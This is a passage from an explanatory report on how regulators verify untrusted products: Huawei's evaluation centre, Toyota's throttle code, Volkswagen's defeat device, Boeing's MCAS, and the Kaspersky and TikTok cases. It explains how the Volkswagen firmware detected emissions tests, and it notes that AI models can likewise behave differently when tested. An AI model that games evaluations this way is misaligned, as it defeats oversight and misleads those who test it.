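The centre's findings still had some influence. NCSC wrote that Huawei's record in software engineering gave it no confidence that the company could fit new chips into old designs safely. NCSC might have given a company with a better record more benefit of the doubt. But it had known about Huawei's record in January, when it still thought it could manage the risk, so the American rules explain the change better.

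They explain the ban on new equipment better than the removal of equipment already in use. NCSC's revised plan would have continued to cover 5G equipment already installed and equipment made before Huawei adapted its designs. NCSC considered removing all Huawei equipment from Britain's fixed and mobile networks but rejected the idea, because replacing so much of it quickly would put the networks at risk. The government's deadline avoided the worst of this risk by giving companies about seven years and covering only 5G, but it went further than NCSC's analysis required. The best argument for removal in that analysis is that later American sanctions might prevent Huawei from maintaining its existing equipment.

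The decision depended heavily on whether other suppliers were available, as fibre broadband shows. NCSC said that in almost any other circumstances it would have recommended excluding Huawei's new equipment from fixed networks as well. But Nokia was the only other major supplier, and relying on one company seemed riskier than continuing with Huawei for a short time. NCSC therefore planned to focus the centre's work on fibre equipment, but warned telephone companies that it might be unable to approve the redesigned products.

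### The centre after the decision

On 1 November 2020 Huawei transferred the centre to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the Entity List. This allowed the work to continue, but Huawei still owned the company indirectly. The company appears to have had three directors, two of them Chinese and the third a former British civil servant who was also a director of Huawei's British company, according to Capacity Media's *Try harder, disappointed UK cyber security report tells Huawei*. The safeguards for the centre's independence did not change, and Ernst & Young continued to audit them.

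The HCSEC Oversight Board reported one new problem with that independence. During 2020, a contractual matter arising from uncertainty about the planned security law had in practice limited NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. The board did not explain the matter, but it insisted that NCSC must be free to choose. This was more serious than late deliveries, because a company that can influence the choice of products can keep its weakest ones away from the reviewers.

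The government published a report in June 2021, covering 2020, and then no more for at least two years. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, from around the middle of 2023, and Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* both repeat a Telegraph story that Nadine Dorries decided to stop publication while she was culture secretary, so the claim depends on one newspaper's reporting. The centre was still working in Banbury, but it was unclear whether anyone was still writing the reports. The responsible department did not comment.

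The reports were still needed after the decision to remove Huawei from 5G, because companies could keep using its 5G equipment until 2027 and the deadline did not apply to its equipment in fixed networks. Without the reports, the public could not tell whether Huawei had kept its promise to provide binary equivalence for all new releases from December 2020, or whether its $2 billion programme, due to finish in 2023, had improved its software.

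## Safety software at Toyota, Volkswagen and Boeing, 2010 to 2020

Huawei's reviewers in Banbury looked for faults that an attacker could exploit. Safety regulators ask whether a product will hurt people when nobody is attacking it. For the ministry's electronic lock, a security claim might be that no burglar can open the door from outside, and a safety claim might be that it will always open from inside during a fire.

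An attacker can search for the one rare combination of conditions that defeats a product and then create it on purpose. Fires and worn-out sensors aren't deliberate, so a safety regulator can ask how often a dangerous combination will occur by chance. In a product that millions of people use, it must still almost never occur. Safety regulators also tend to assume that a manufacturer may be mistaken but isn't trying to deceive them, which was wrong in Volkswagen's case.

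### NASA's search of Toyota's code

Toyota gave its Camry an electronic throttle in the 2002 model year. Sensors measured the position of the accelerator pedal, and a computer controlled how far the valve that lets air into the engine opened. Some drivers complained that their Toyotas had sped up by themselves, and in 2010 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, asked NASA whether the electronics could be the cause.

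NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) puts complaints of unintended acceleration at about one a year for every 100,000 vehicles. A fault that rare would almost never appear on a test drive, so NASA's engineers had to look for it in the design and the source code.

The software study lasted from mid-April to mid-August 2010 and concentrated on one version of the 2005 Camry. NASA's engineers worked in offices that Toyota controlled, on computers that Toyota supplied, and agreed not to take any code away. Toyota otherwise cooperated well, flying in specialists from Japan, holding several meetings a day with the team and answering more than 100 formal requests.

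The team first scanned the source code for common mistakes with three programs, since each tends to find different ones. It also used model checking, in which engineers write a simplified model of part of the software and a computer works through every sequence of events the model allows. For the ministry's lock, engineers using a model that included the power supply would find that a power cut after four wrong attempts resets the count. Model checking can prove that a fault is absent, but only from the model. Finally, the team simulated the throttle controls and fed the simulation unusual signals.

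NASA engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code for a way the software could open the throttle wide without recording a fault, and found none. They did find a hardware fault in one pedal, where a hair-like crystal of tin had grown between two contacts and caused a partial short circuit. The car could accelerate by itself only if a second, very specific fault followed, and the engineers saw no sign in warranty records that this was happening.

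NASA found no proof that Toyota's electronics had caused unintended acceleration, but wrote that this "does not mean it could not occur". The U.S. Department of Transportation's public summary quoted NASA's lead engineer as saying the agency had found "no evidence" that an electronic malfunction caused large unintended accelerations. Both statements were accurate, but a driver who read only the second could easily have taken it for proof that the electronics were safe. NASA also did not evaluate how Toyota managed safety hazards during design. The advocacy group Safety Research and Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how the two agencies had reached their conclusions.

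### The review a jury heard about

A second team later spent much longer examining Toyota's code. Michael Barr, a software engineer working for people who were suing Toyota, led seven engineers who began work in a secure room in Maryland in January 2012, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013). In October 2013 he testified in Oklahoma about a 2007 crash that injured a Camry's driver and killed her passenger.

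The Camry's main processor ran 24 programs, called tasks, at the same time. *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr's slides for the jury, concentrated on one that he called Task X because its name was confidential. Task X calculated how far the throttle should open and contained the main protections against a faulty pedal signal. If it stopped, the throttle could stay open and those protections would stop too. Barr said that a change to one bit, a single 0 or 1 in the processor's memory, could stop Task X.

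Engineers confirmed part of this by deliberately stopping the task in a test vehicle. With cruise control set to 68 miles an hour, the car accelerated past 90, and no protection intervened for 30 seconds. If the driver was already pressing the brake when the task stopped, a separate monitoring chip cut engine power only after the driver fully released the brake, which few people would do in a car that was speeding up.

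Barr's team reached a different conclusion from NASA's partly because it had about 18 months instead of four. But the two teams also had different information:

| Subject | What NASA understood | What Barr reported |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic correction of memory errors | Present | Absent |
| Duplicate copies of critical data | Kept | Missing for several items, including the throttle command |
| Most of the stack that the software could use | 41% | At least 94% |
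| Source code of the monitoring chip | Not provided | Reviewed |

The stack is an area of memory where programs keep temporary data. If they use more than the available space, they overwrite the adjacent memory, which in the Camry included the operating system's records of its tasks. This was a remote danger if the programs used 41 per cent of the stack, but a plausible one if they used 94 per cent.

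Barr said that Toyota had given NASA the 41 per cent figure and had let the agency believe that the memory corrected its own errors. NASA's report does list error correction among the car's protections. Source code doesn't show what kind of memory chip a company has bought, so NASA could have read every line and still been wrong about the memory. When a reviewer has to get such facts from the company, the reviewer should check them on the finished product.

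Barr used the car's stopping distance, a witness's account of the driver braking and the lack of any mechanical explanation to infer that software caused the crash. This did not prove it, and he acknowledged that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty because restarting the car removed the evidence. Stopping a task on purpose shows what happens next, but not how often a task stops by itself. A critique in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) argued that the Task X theory did not withstand technical scrutiny. Its author had since taken work from several car manufacturers, and Barr had worked for the plaintiffs, so both had a financial interest in the dispute.

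The jury nevertheless found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled hours later, before the jury could decide on punitive damages (Safety Research and Strategies, 2013). The verdict is weak evidence about the thousands of other complaints, because the jury considered a single crash and a civil jury needs to find only that a cause is more likely than not. NASA traced some of the other complaints to floor mats, sticking pedals or drivers' mistakes.

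NASA and Barr agreed that letting the brake override the throttle would be a useful precaution. A driver who pumps the brakes while the throttle is wide open soon loses power assistance. Koopman (2014), the plaintiffs' other software expert, wrote that holding the car still then takes an average of 175 pounds of force on the pedal. NASA observed that an override would protect drivers whether the cause of the open throttle was electronic, mechanical or in the software. Barr thought Toyota could have added one to the monitoring chip at no cost per car. A regulator that requires such a feature can test it directly, and relies less on proof that 280,000 lines of code contain no fatal mistake.

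### Three diesel cars leave the laboratory

To test a car's exhaust, regulators put the car on rollers and have a driver follow a set pattern of speeds. One American test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11 miles. The pattern is public, so every manufacturer faces the same test and any laboratory can repeat it, but manufacturers also know in advance exactly how the car will be driven.

In 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could meet strict American limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases. It hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three cars on the road. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) report that the award was about $69,000.

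The engineers fitted portable instruments to the cars and drove them on five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported these results:

| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the US limit | Official laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
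| Vehicle A | 15 to 35 times the limit | Below the limit |
| Vehicle B | 5 to 20 times the limit | Below the limit |
| Vehicle C | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hills | Not part of the laboratory tests |

Ordinary explanations, such as a fault or a cold engine, didn't fit these results well. None of the cars showed a fault code. The road tests began with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones, while the laboratory test included a cold start. Vehicle B's emissions averaged six times the limit over a journey of nearly 4,000 kilometres, but the car could meet the limit at a steady speed on flat motorways, so its equipment worked.

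The report didn't accuse anyone of cheating, and said that three cars were too few to support wider conclusions. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens.

The road tests could show that something was wrong but not why, so Volkswagen could offer other explanations. According to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the university's engine research centre, the tests took place between March and May 2013, but Volkswagen's engineers did not admit to California's air regulator that they had used a "defeat device" until 3 September 2015. In the meantime, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. It confessed because it risked losing sales after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel cars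 without an adequate explanation.

### How the engine software recognised a test

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues traced the deception to the engine's firmware, the binary stored in its control computer. The software calculated a value that determined whether the car would run in its clean mode. This value was called the "acoustic condition", although the name suggests a connection to engine noise.

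When the engine started, Volkswagen's software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the fuel, oil and coolant. If these fell within wide limits, it treated the journey as a possible test. It then compared the distance travelled over time with several stored profiles, one or more for each known test. For example, if an official test covered 6 kilometres in its first ten minutes, the profile might allow between 5 and 7, so a car that had travelled 12 kilometres by then would not match. Once the journey had gone outside the limits of every profile, the software switched the car to its ordinary settings.

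Those settings made the car cheaper or more pleasant to run. For example, an engine can reduce nitrogen oxides by feeding some of its exhaust back into the cylinders, but this produces more soot, which wears out the soot filter. New York State alleged in a legal complaint that without those settings, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles instead of the required 120,000.

If the software wrongly classified a commute as a test, the car merely ran cleanly for a while, so that kind of mistake did not defeat the method. The method failed on the California roads because the engineers were driving real journeys, whose times and distances soon ruled out every test stored in the software. Tests had to be realistic as well as unannounced, because an unannounced test on rollers would not have been enough if it had followed the usual pattern.

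Some Volkswagen firmware released in December 2014 also checked the steering wheel, which drivers hardly turn when a car is tested on rollers. For certain profiles, if the driver turned the wheel more than 20 degrees for about a second, the firmware treated the car as not being tested. California's regulator was already investigating the company's cars by then.

Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searched for this method in 926 firmware files, obtained from Volkswagen's repair website and from car enthusiasts, and flagged 406 of them. The program was far quicker than testing cars on rollers, but the researchers first had to learn what to look for, partly from leaked technical documents. It could not automatically find a simpler, timer-based device that they had discovered by hand in a Fiat. A test lasts about half an hour at most, so a car with a timer can run cleanly for that long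 and pollute more afterwards.

Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, concluded that "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore", according to UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*. Road tests are harder to repeat than dynamometer tests in a laboratory, because traffic, hills and weather vary, so a regulator still needs laboratory tests to compare cars fairly. It can use surprise road tests to check whether the laboratory results match a car's emissions on the road, and examine the code when they don't. The same problem arises with AI models that behave differently when tested.

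### Boeing's 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a wrong reading.

Boeing had given the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which tended to lift the nose in some steep manoeuvres. To counteract this, Boeing added a software function called MCAS. If a sensor showed that the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so it could not distinguish a faulty reading from a real danger.

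In Boeing's original design, MCAS worked only at high speed, needed a second signal to act, and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, removed the need for the second signal and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing had described MCAS as a minor function, but these changes made it much more dangerous if its sensor failed.

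The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to approve the aircraft, but it let Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing chose, paid and managed these employees, who numbered about 1,500. An FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents describing the more powerful version of MCAS. Some FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but the agency's key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements said they did not. Pilots' manuals didn't explain MCAS, and most pilots learned of it after the first crash.

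Congressional investigators also found that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the session, but none reported it to the agency, and the rules didn't clearly require them to.

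Boeing had a strong reason to present MCAS as a small change. It had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots moving from older 737s needed simulator training. In a settlement with prosecutors in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for training. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. These pilots dealt with the FAA directly, so delegation was not the only reason the FAA lacked information. But delegation left the FAA with fewer engineers who knew the aircraft well enough to notice what was missing.

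### Why regulators delegate, and the 2020 reform

The FAA and its predecessors had delegated some checks since the 1920s, for defensible reasons. A manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft better than anyone else, and much of the work is routine. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators in March 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Even with the money, the agency would have struggled to hire so many specialists. Britain's NCSC expected the same difficulty with Huawei's redesigned equipment.

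Huawei also paid the people who checked its products, but they sent their findings directly to NCSC. Boeing's representatives reported mainly to Boeing managers, who could decide what to tell the FAA. These cases suggest that whether reviewers can report problems directly to the government matters even more than who pays them.

In December 2020, Congress tried to improve communication between the FAA and the manufacturers' employees who act for it by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act kept delegation but gave the FAA power to approve these employees. It also required FAA advisers to work with them, protected their right to contact the agency and introduced penalties for managers who pressure them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. For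 critical design features, the FAA must now check a manufacturer's assumptions about how people will react before it delegates safety findings that depend on them. This rule would have required the FAA to check Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure within four seconds.

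## Kaspersky and TikTok, whose verification offers were judged insufficient, 2017 to 2026

Congress could tighten the rules for Boeing because Boeing answers to American law. Kaspersky, an anti-virus company based in Moscow, and TikTok, a video app that belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance, also had to obey governments that the United States regards as adversaries. Both companies offered American officials close inspection of their software. The officials replied that inspection could not show what a company would do if its own government gave it an order.

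### The 2017 ban and Kaspersky's reply

In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to find any Kaspersky software on their computers and start removing it within about three months. Congress wrote the ban into law that December.

The government was worried about abilities that any anti-virus program needs and that a spy would also want. The program reads the files on a computer, sends suspicious ones to the company for analysis and accepts new instructions many times a week. In October 2017 American newspapers reported that Russian intelligence had used Kaspersky's software to find secret files on the home computer of someone who worked for the National Security Agency. Kaspersky said that its software had collected the files while looking for malware, and that the company had deleted them after realising what they were. The accounts differ on who got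 the files, but in both, an ordinary virus scan had exposed American secrets to people in Russia.

Kaspersky announced a transparency programme the same month. In 2018 it opened a centre in Zurich where governments and business customers could read its source code and virus updates, much as visitors to Microsoft's centres can read the Windows source code. An accounting firm later examined how Kaspersky developed and released those updates, and issued a SOC 2 report. Kaspersky also later obtained a certificate under ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. It moved storage of some customers' data to Switzerland, including threat-related data from North America.

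These measures gave customers useful evidence about the product and the company's procedures, but less useful evidence about how the company would act in the future. Storing data in Zurich makes it harder for Russian police to seize a server, but it doesn't help much if engineers in Moscow can log in to it.

### The Commerce Department's decision in 2024

The 2017 ban covered only government computers. In August 2021 the Justice Department asked the Commerce Department to review Kaspersky's sales to everyone else in the United States. Commerce demanded documents from the company, met its representatives and sent it a preliminary decision in October 2023. In June 2024 it banned the sale of Kaspersky's anti-virus and cybersecurity products to Americans, the first decision of its kind, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software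 for U.S. Customers*.

Commerce wrote in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) that the risk came from whether the products "can be used strategically to cause harm to the United States". It did not claim that the software was bad at catching viruses. It gave three reasons for thinking the products could be used this way.

One was Russia's legal power over the company. Kaspersky developed much of its software in Russia, where its founder and majority owner lived, and Russian law requires companies to help the FSB, the security service. Kaspersky did not dispute either point. It offered to change the staffing and operations of its American business, but Commerce replied that employees in Russia would still have access to American customers' systems.

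Commerce was also concerned about how much data the software could access. Anti-virus programs work in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which gives them access to everything on the device. Kaspersky's software could also send suspicious files to the company, which decided what counted as suspicious and could change the definition daily. Someone could therefore make the software search for particular documents by changing the definitions, without changing the program. Kaspersky answered that its staff in Russia could see only data that did not identify anyone. Commerce pointed out that this restriction was company policy, which Kaspersky's leaders could change at any time.

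The third reason was Kaspersky's control of updates. The company could send a harmful update to chosen customers, or withhold a protective one and leave them open to a known virus. Kaspersky described its safeguards against malicious code, but the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that the company could do harm without sending any. It knew which devices ran which software, and its worldwide virus scanning often gave it early knowledge of new flaws. It could pass this information to Russian hackers.

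Kaspersky had proposed keeping American data in the United States and having an independent reviewer check both the data that customers sent to the company and the updates it sent back. TechRadar's *Kaspersky offered third-party review of code before ban from US markets* quotes the company's complaint that its proposal "was simply ignored". This is hard to reconcile with the determination. Commerce asked for more details six days after receiving Kaspersky's written response, and wrote that it had considered the proposed measures both separately and together. But it put its detailed reasons in a confidential appendix to protect business information, so outsiders cannot judge how well it answered the offer.

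The two-way review would have made a crude attack, such as an update that copied every document on a computer, much riskier for Kaspersky. A withheld update would have been harder to detect, although a reviewer could have compared the updates American customers received with those sent elsewhere. No review of traffic would have detected an engineer in Moscow telling an intelligence officer about a flaw. Checking each update thoroughly would also have delayed protection against new viruses, which customers were paying for.

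Commerce sometimes demanded too much. It wrote that none of the measures for protecting data would be "completely effective", a standard that no audit or code review could meet. The published decision also gives no example of Kaspersky misusing its access, but Commerce did not need to prove misuse. American customers could buy anti-virus software from many other companies, so even a small chance of sabotage was difficult to justify.

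Kaspersky had to stop making new sales on 20 July 2024 and stop sending updates to existing customers on 29 September. The gap gave customers time to switch, since anti-virus software that no longer receives updates soon becomes a risk itself. The ban exempted training and purely informational reports. Kaspersky said that its American business was no longer viable and began to close it, according to International Trade Insights, a law firm's blog. The United States had provided just under a tenth of Kaspersky's revenue in 2023.

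### What TikTok offered in Project Texas

ByteDance entered the American market in 2017 by buying Musical.ly, a short-video app. In August 2020, on the advice of a committee of agency heads that reviews foreign purchases, President Trump ordered it to sell TikTok's American business. ByteDance sued, and in February 2021 the court paused the case so that the company could negotiate with the new Biden administration. TikTok submitted its last proposal in August 2022, and it relied heavily on Oracle, an American software and cloud company. Bloomberg Government's *Oracle’s Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025) reports that the two companies spent several years and billions of dollars on their partnership, known as Project Texas.

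The proposal put a separate company, TikTok U.S. Data Security, in charge of the app's daily operation in the United States. David Newman, a senior Justice Department official, described the proposal's terms in a court declaration (U.S. government, 2024). The government would approve the new company's senior managers and its three directors, who would have no ties to ByteDance. However, the company would still be owned by TikTok, which ByteDance owned.

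Oracle would store Americans' personal data on its own servers in the United States, and TikTok would delete the data within 18 months. ByteDance could see this protected data only in listed situations, such as a worldwide cyberattack. But some information could still go to China, including anything users had made public or agreed to share.

Oracle would also control the route that software took from ByteDance to an American phone:

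1. ByteDance's engineers write a change and send the source code to a transparency centre that Oracle runs.
2. Oracle inspects the change. Until it has finished, the code does not run on the American service.
3. Oracle builds the app from the inspected code and sends the binary to the app stores.

TikTok described the last step in written testimony to Maryland legislators. It was the best part of the design because when the reviewer builds and delivers the product, nobody has to prove afterwards that it matches the reviewed code. Huawei's reviewers in Banbury spent years trying to prove this for Huawei's products.

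Other outside firms would monitor and audit the arrangement, and the government could fine TikTok or have Oracle temporarily stop the app if TikTok broke certain rules. The government never signed the agreement, but TikTok put parts of it into practice. In March 2023, officials told the company that the proposal was not enough and that ByteDance would have to sell. They also wanted the source code moved out of China, according to a TikTok letter quoted in Fortune (2024).

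### Two billion lines of code

ByteDance told officials in 2022 that TikTok's source code contained 2 billion lines, about 40 times Newman's figure for Windows. According to Newman, Oracle estimated that it would take three years to review the code, and ByteDance was constantly changing it.

At the 100 lines an hour that California's reviewers estimated for voting machines, 10,000 people would need a year to review 2 billion lines once. Oracle therefore probably assumed in its estimate that automated tools would do most of the review. TikTok's side replied that standard industry methods would speed it up. The draft agreement gave Oracle 180 days for its initial inspection, which would have meant covering about 11 million lines a day. Tools can scan code that quickly, but, as Wheeler warned, a saboteur can test malicious code against them first. Oracle could also have concentrated on the most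 sensitive parts, as California's reviewers did, but someone hiding a backdoor could have put it elsewhere.

The U.S. government had a better argument, which did not depend on the size of the code. Newman wrote that China could influence what Americans saw even if Oracle checked every line. TikTok's employees can push a chosen video to more viewers, a practice the company calls heating, and viewers cannot tell when this has happened. Heating has an ordinary commercial use, so a reviewer who found the code for it would have no reason to object, and could not tell from the code why employees had promoted a particular video.

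Newman gave the example of a foreign adversary invading an American ally. Videos criticising America's support for the ally might spread on TikTok because people like them, because the app's staff consider them newsworthy or because the Chinese government has asked for them, and the result on the screen would be the same in each case.

Records of who promoted each video, and why, would have been more useful here than source code. TikTok said that people in the United States reviewed every video promoted there and that the new company approved each decision. The government answered that the new company's staff would not resist pressure from China even if they recognised it. This is one of the government's less convincing claims, because the government itself would have approved the company's directors and senior managers.

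Its objection about data was stronger. ByteDance needed information about American users to improve the recommendation system, so the agreement allowed regular transfers to China. Oracle and the auditors could see data leaving, but could not see what ByteDance did with it or whether Chinese officials had asked for it. Chinese law forbids companies from revealing such requests.

Newman compared TikTok with a Chinese-owned business near an American military base. The government might let that business operate if no Chinese citizen entered the building. A guard could check identity papers at the door, and an inspector could compare the visitors' log with video of the entrance. In TikTok's case, however, a permitted transfer and a forbidden one could look the same.

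### The question of trust

Officials concluded that they would have to rely on ByteDance's good faith, and they gave reasons not to. In 2022 ByteDance fired four internal auditors who, according to press reports, had improperly tracked journalists' internet addresses. Current or former staff told investigators that employees had sent each other restricted American data through an office messaging system with servers in China. Newman acknowledged that the agreement was unsigned when the journalists were tracked, so ByteDance had not broken it. But the incident showed that creating a new company had not, by itself, cut off ByteDance's access.

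Christopher Simkins, an expert TikTok hired for the case, assumed that ByteDance posed a high threat but still thought the agreement would deal with it effectively, "if implemented as written". The government mainly doubted whether ByteDance would implement it that way.

The two sides also disagreed about the government's power to stop the app. TikTok called it a "kill switch" and said no comparable agreement had ever included such a strong remedy. Newman replied that the government could use it only for listed violations, most of them easy to see, such as running code that Oracle had not reviewed. The government could not stop the app merely because intelligence agencies thought China was manipulating the recommendations. TikTok could also have challenged each step. The power still went further than that of Britain's oversight board, which could not stop anyone from using Huawei's equipment.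 But it was best suited to open violations, and officials feared secret cooperation with Beijing.

### The court rulings

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the app from January 2025 unless ByteDance sold TikTok's American operations. TikTok argued that the law violated the constitutional right to free speech, and presented Project Texas as a less drastic solution.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the challenge on 6 December 2024 in *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024). The judges accepted that the proposed agreement would reduce the government's concerns "to some extent". They treated the dispute over the adequacy of Oracle's review as a matter of judgement, and deferred to the government on national security. They therefore made no technical finding that the review would have failed, and did not have to decide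 whether 180 days was enough or whether Oracle's tools worked.

The D.C. Circuit also recorded the government's admission that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw. But the government said that ByteDance and TikTok had censored content outside China in response to Chinese demands, and the judges found it striking that TikTok never squarely denied manipulating content at China's direction.

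The judges also objected that Project Texas might itself threaten free speech, because officials who could halt a major communications platform would be closely involved in running it. A sale would avoid this problem. More effective supervision of a media company, unlike that of a lock manufacturer, may give a government more power over what people can say there.

The Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on 17 January 2025, with no dissent. It relied only on the danger that China could collect the personal data of 170 million Americans, and did not decide whether the fear of manipulation would have been enough. The Court rejected the proposed agreement with little discussion, because the legal test it applied did not require the government to choose the option that restricted speech least, provided that the law was not much broader than necessary. The justices called their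 ruling narrow and wrote that a law against any other company would need separate consideration.

### Proof of past misuse and fear of future orders

Both companies could fairly complain that the government had never publicly shown that Russia or China had used their software against Americans under a secret order. They also could not see some of the evidence. Newman's published declaration has many blacked-out paragraphs, including some about trust and monitoring, and the government gave the courts classified material that was withheld from TikTok's lawyers. The Supreme Court did not use that material. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was pleased by this, because a party normally has the chance to disprove the evidence against it.

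The complaint is weaker for TikTok than for Kaspersky, because ByteDance employees had misused data on their own initiative. It also doesn't answer the government's main argument, that even a company with a perfect record may have to obey an order in the future.

The company has no way to disprove this argument. If officials fear that it will obey a hostile government in the future, better evidence about its software cannot settle the matter, and the company could spend billions of dollars on inspection without getting any closer to approval. Officials could have told TikTok this sooner, but they negotiated over Oracle's role and the details of code review for about two years before saying that only a sale would be enough.

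Britain decided differently about Huawei. It knew that the company was subject to Chinese law, yet relied on a Huawei-owned evaluation centre for about ten years. But Britain's intelligence agency directed the centre's work, and British telephone companies controlled their own networks. A company that runs an app and receives its users' data every day has many more chances to misuse its position than an equipment supplier has.

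### The joint venture of January 2026

President Trump returned to office the day after the ban took effect and repeatedly delayed its enforcement. In September 2025 one of his officials described a new plan in which Oracle would oversee the security of a licensed copy of TikTok's recommendation system (Fortune, 2025). Critics told Bloomberg Government that this plan repeated an earlier, flawed one. The deal closed in January 2026 and created a joint venture that owns TikTok's American operations.

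| Subject | Proposal of 2022 | Joint venture of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's share of the company running the American service | 100%, through TikTok | 19.9% |
| Recommendation system | ByteDance develops it | ByteDance licenses it, and the joint venture retrains it |
| Source code review | Oracle inspects | The joint venture inspects, and Oracle assists |
| Oracle's share | None | 15% |

The change in ownership matters because ByteDance can no longer simply instruct the company that runs the service, and most of the owners would lose money if a scandal drove away users. But ByteDance still supplies the recommendation system. The 2024 law barred any operational relationship with ByteDance after a sale, including cooperation on that system, although it left the President to decide whether a sale qualified. Schifrin, in *National security experts argue U.S. TikTok deal falls short*, reported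 that the administration considered Americans protected from Chinese influence, but that many experts disagreed.

Retraining addresses a problem that source code review cannot. TikTok's system picks a group of videos that might suit a user, then scores and ranks them with machine-learning models, which contain numbers learned from the behaviour of earlier users. If ByteDance had trained a model to score videos about Taiwan slightly lower, that preference would be stored in those numbers, and a reviewer could read all the source code without finding it.

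"Retraining" could mean training a new model from scratch on American data, which would remove the old numbers, or adjusting the existing model, which might leave some of the preference in place. The result would also depend on which data the joint venture used and whether ByteDance's code still set the model's objective.

Oracle has a conflict of interest too. Under Project Texas it would have been a paid contractor. It now owns part of the business whose software it helps to check, so it could lose money by delaying a popular feature or reporting a serious problem. Its reputation as a seller of secure computing gives it some reason to be strict, but an inspector with no stake in the joint venture would be more convincing.

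Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat who had opposed the 2024 law, wrote to the joint venture and Oracle in May 2026. According to his office, he pointed out to the joint venture that TikTok's algorithms still contained an estimated 2 billion lines of code. Markey (2026) complained to Oracle that it had refused to give his staff more information about its role, and asked for copies of its contracts and for answers by 18 June.

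His questions show how little the companies had made public four months after the deal. He asked whether Oracle's employees would read any source code themselves or only confirm that the joint venture had done so, and whether anyone had finished reviewing the code that ByteDance originally licensed. He also asked which models the joint venture would retrain, on what data, and when it would start using them.

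Markey also raised the possibility that China might hide malicious code in an urgent security patch. The joint venture would then have to choose between reviewing the patch hastily and installing it late. It could reduce the danger by writing urgent fixes itself, but it would need engineers who knew ByteDance's code well enough.

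## Audit reports and signed statements in government procurement, 2011 to 2026

Any buyer of software that changes constantly has the same problem with updates as TikTok's joint venture. Suppose the ministry's lock company starts running a cloud service. The door codes are now on the company's servers, guards open doors through a web page, and engineers change the software several times a day. The ministry has no binary to test, and a security certificate for one version would be out of date within hours.

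Buyers in this position check the company instead. They ask who can change the code, who can log in to the servers and how quickly the company fixes known flaws. The answers change much more slowly than the software, so one examination can cover hundreds of updates. But the examination only provides evidence about the company's process, so the lock service could still contain the backdoor that accepts one twelve-digit number.

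### SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP

For a SOC 2 report, such as the one Kaspersky obtained, an accounting firm assesses a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes its service and lists its own controls, such as a rule that managers close a departing employee's account within a day. For a Type 2 report, the more thorough version, the accountants test whether staff followed these rules over several months. They might check the accounts of 25 former employees and find that one stayed open for nine days after the person left. They would record the exception but could still give a favourable opinion.

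Kaspersky also obtained a certificate under ISO 27001. To get one, a company must identify its information security risks, choose controls to deal with them and regularly check that the controls work. A certification body audits these arrangements. The company decides which offices and services to include, so the ministry would have to check that the certificate covers the lock service.

The US government created FedRAMP in 2011, when it told agencies to prefer cloud services. Until then, each agency vetted cloud services on its own, according to the news organisation ProPublica. Under FedRAMP, a cloud company describes its defences in a *system security plan*, and an outside assessor tests them against a federal list of requirements. FedRAMP's staff review the results, which agencies can then reuse.

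| | SOC 2 (Type 2) | ISO 27001 | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the examiner checks | Whether staff followed the company's listed controls | Whether the company manages its security risks systematically | Whether a cloud service meets federal requirements |
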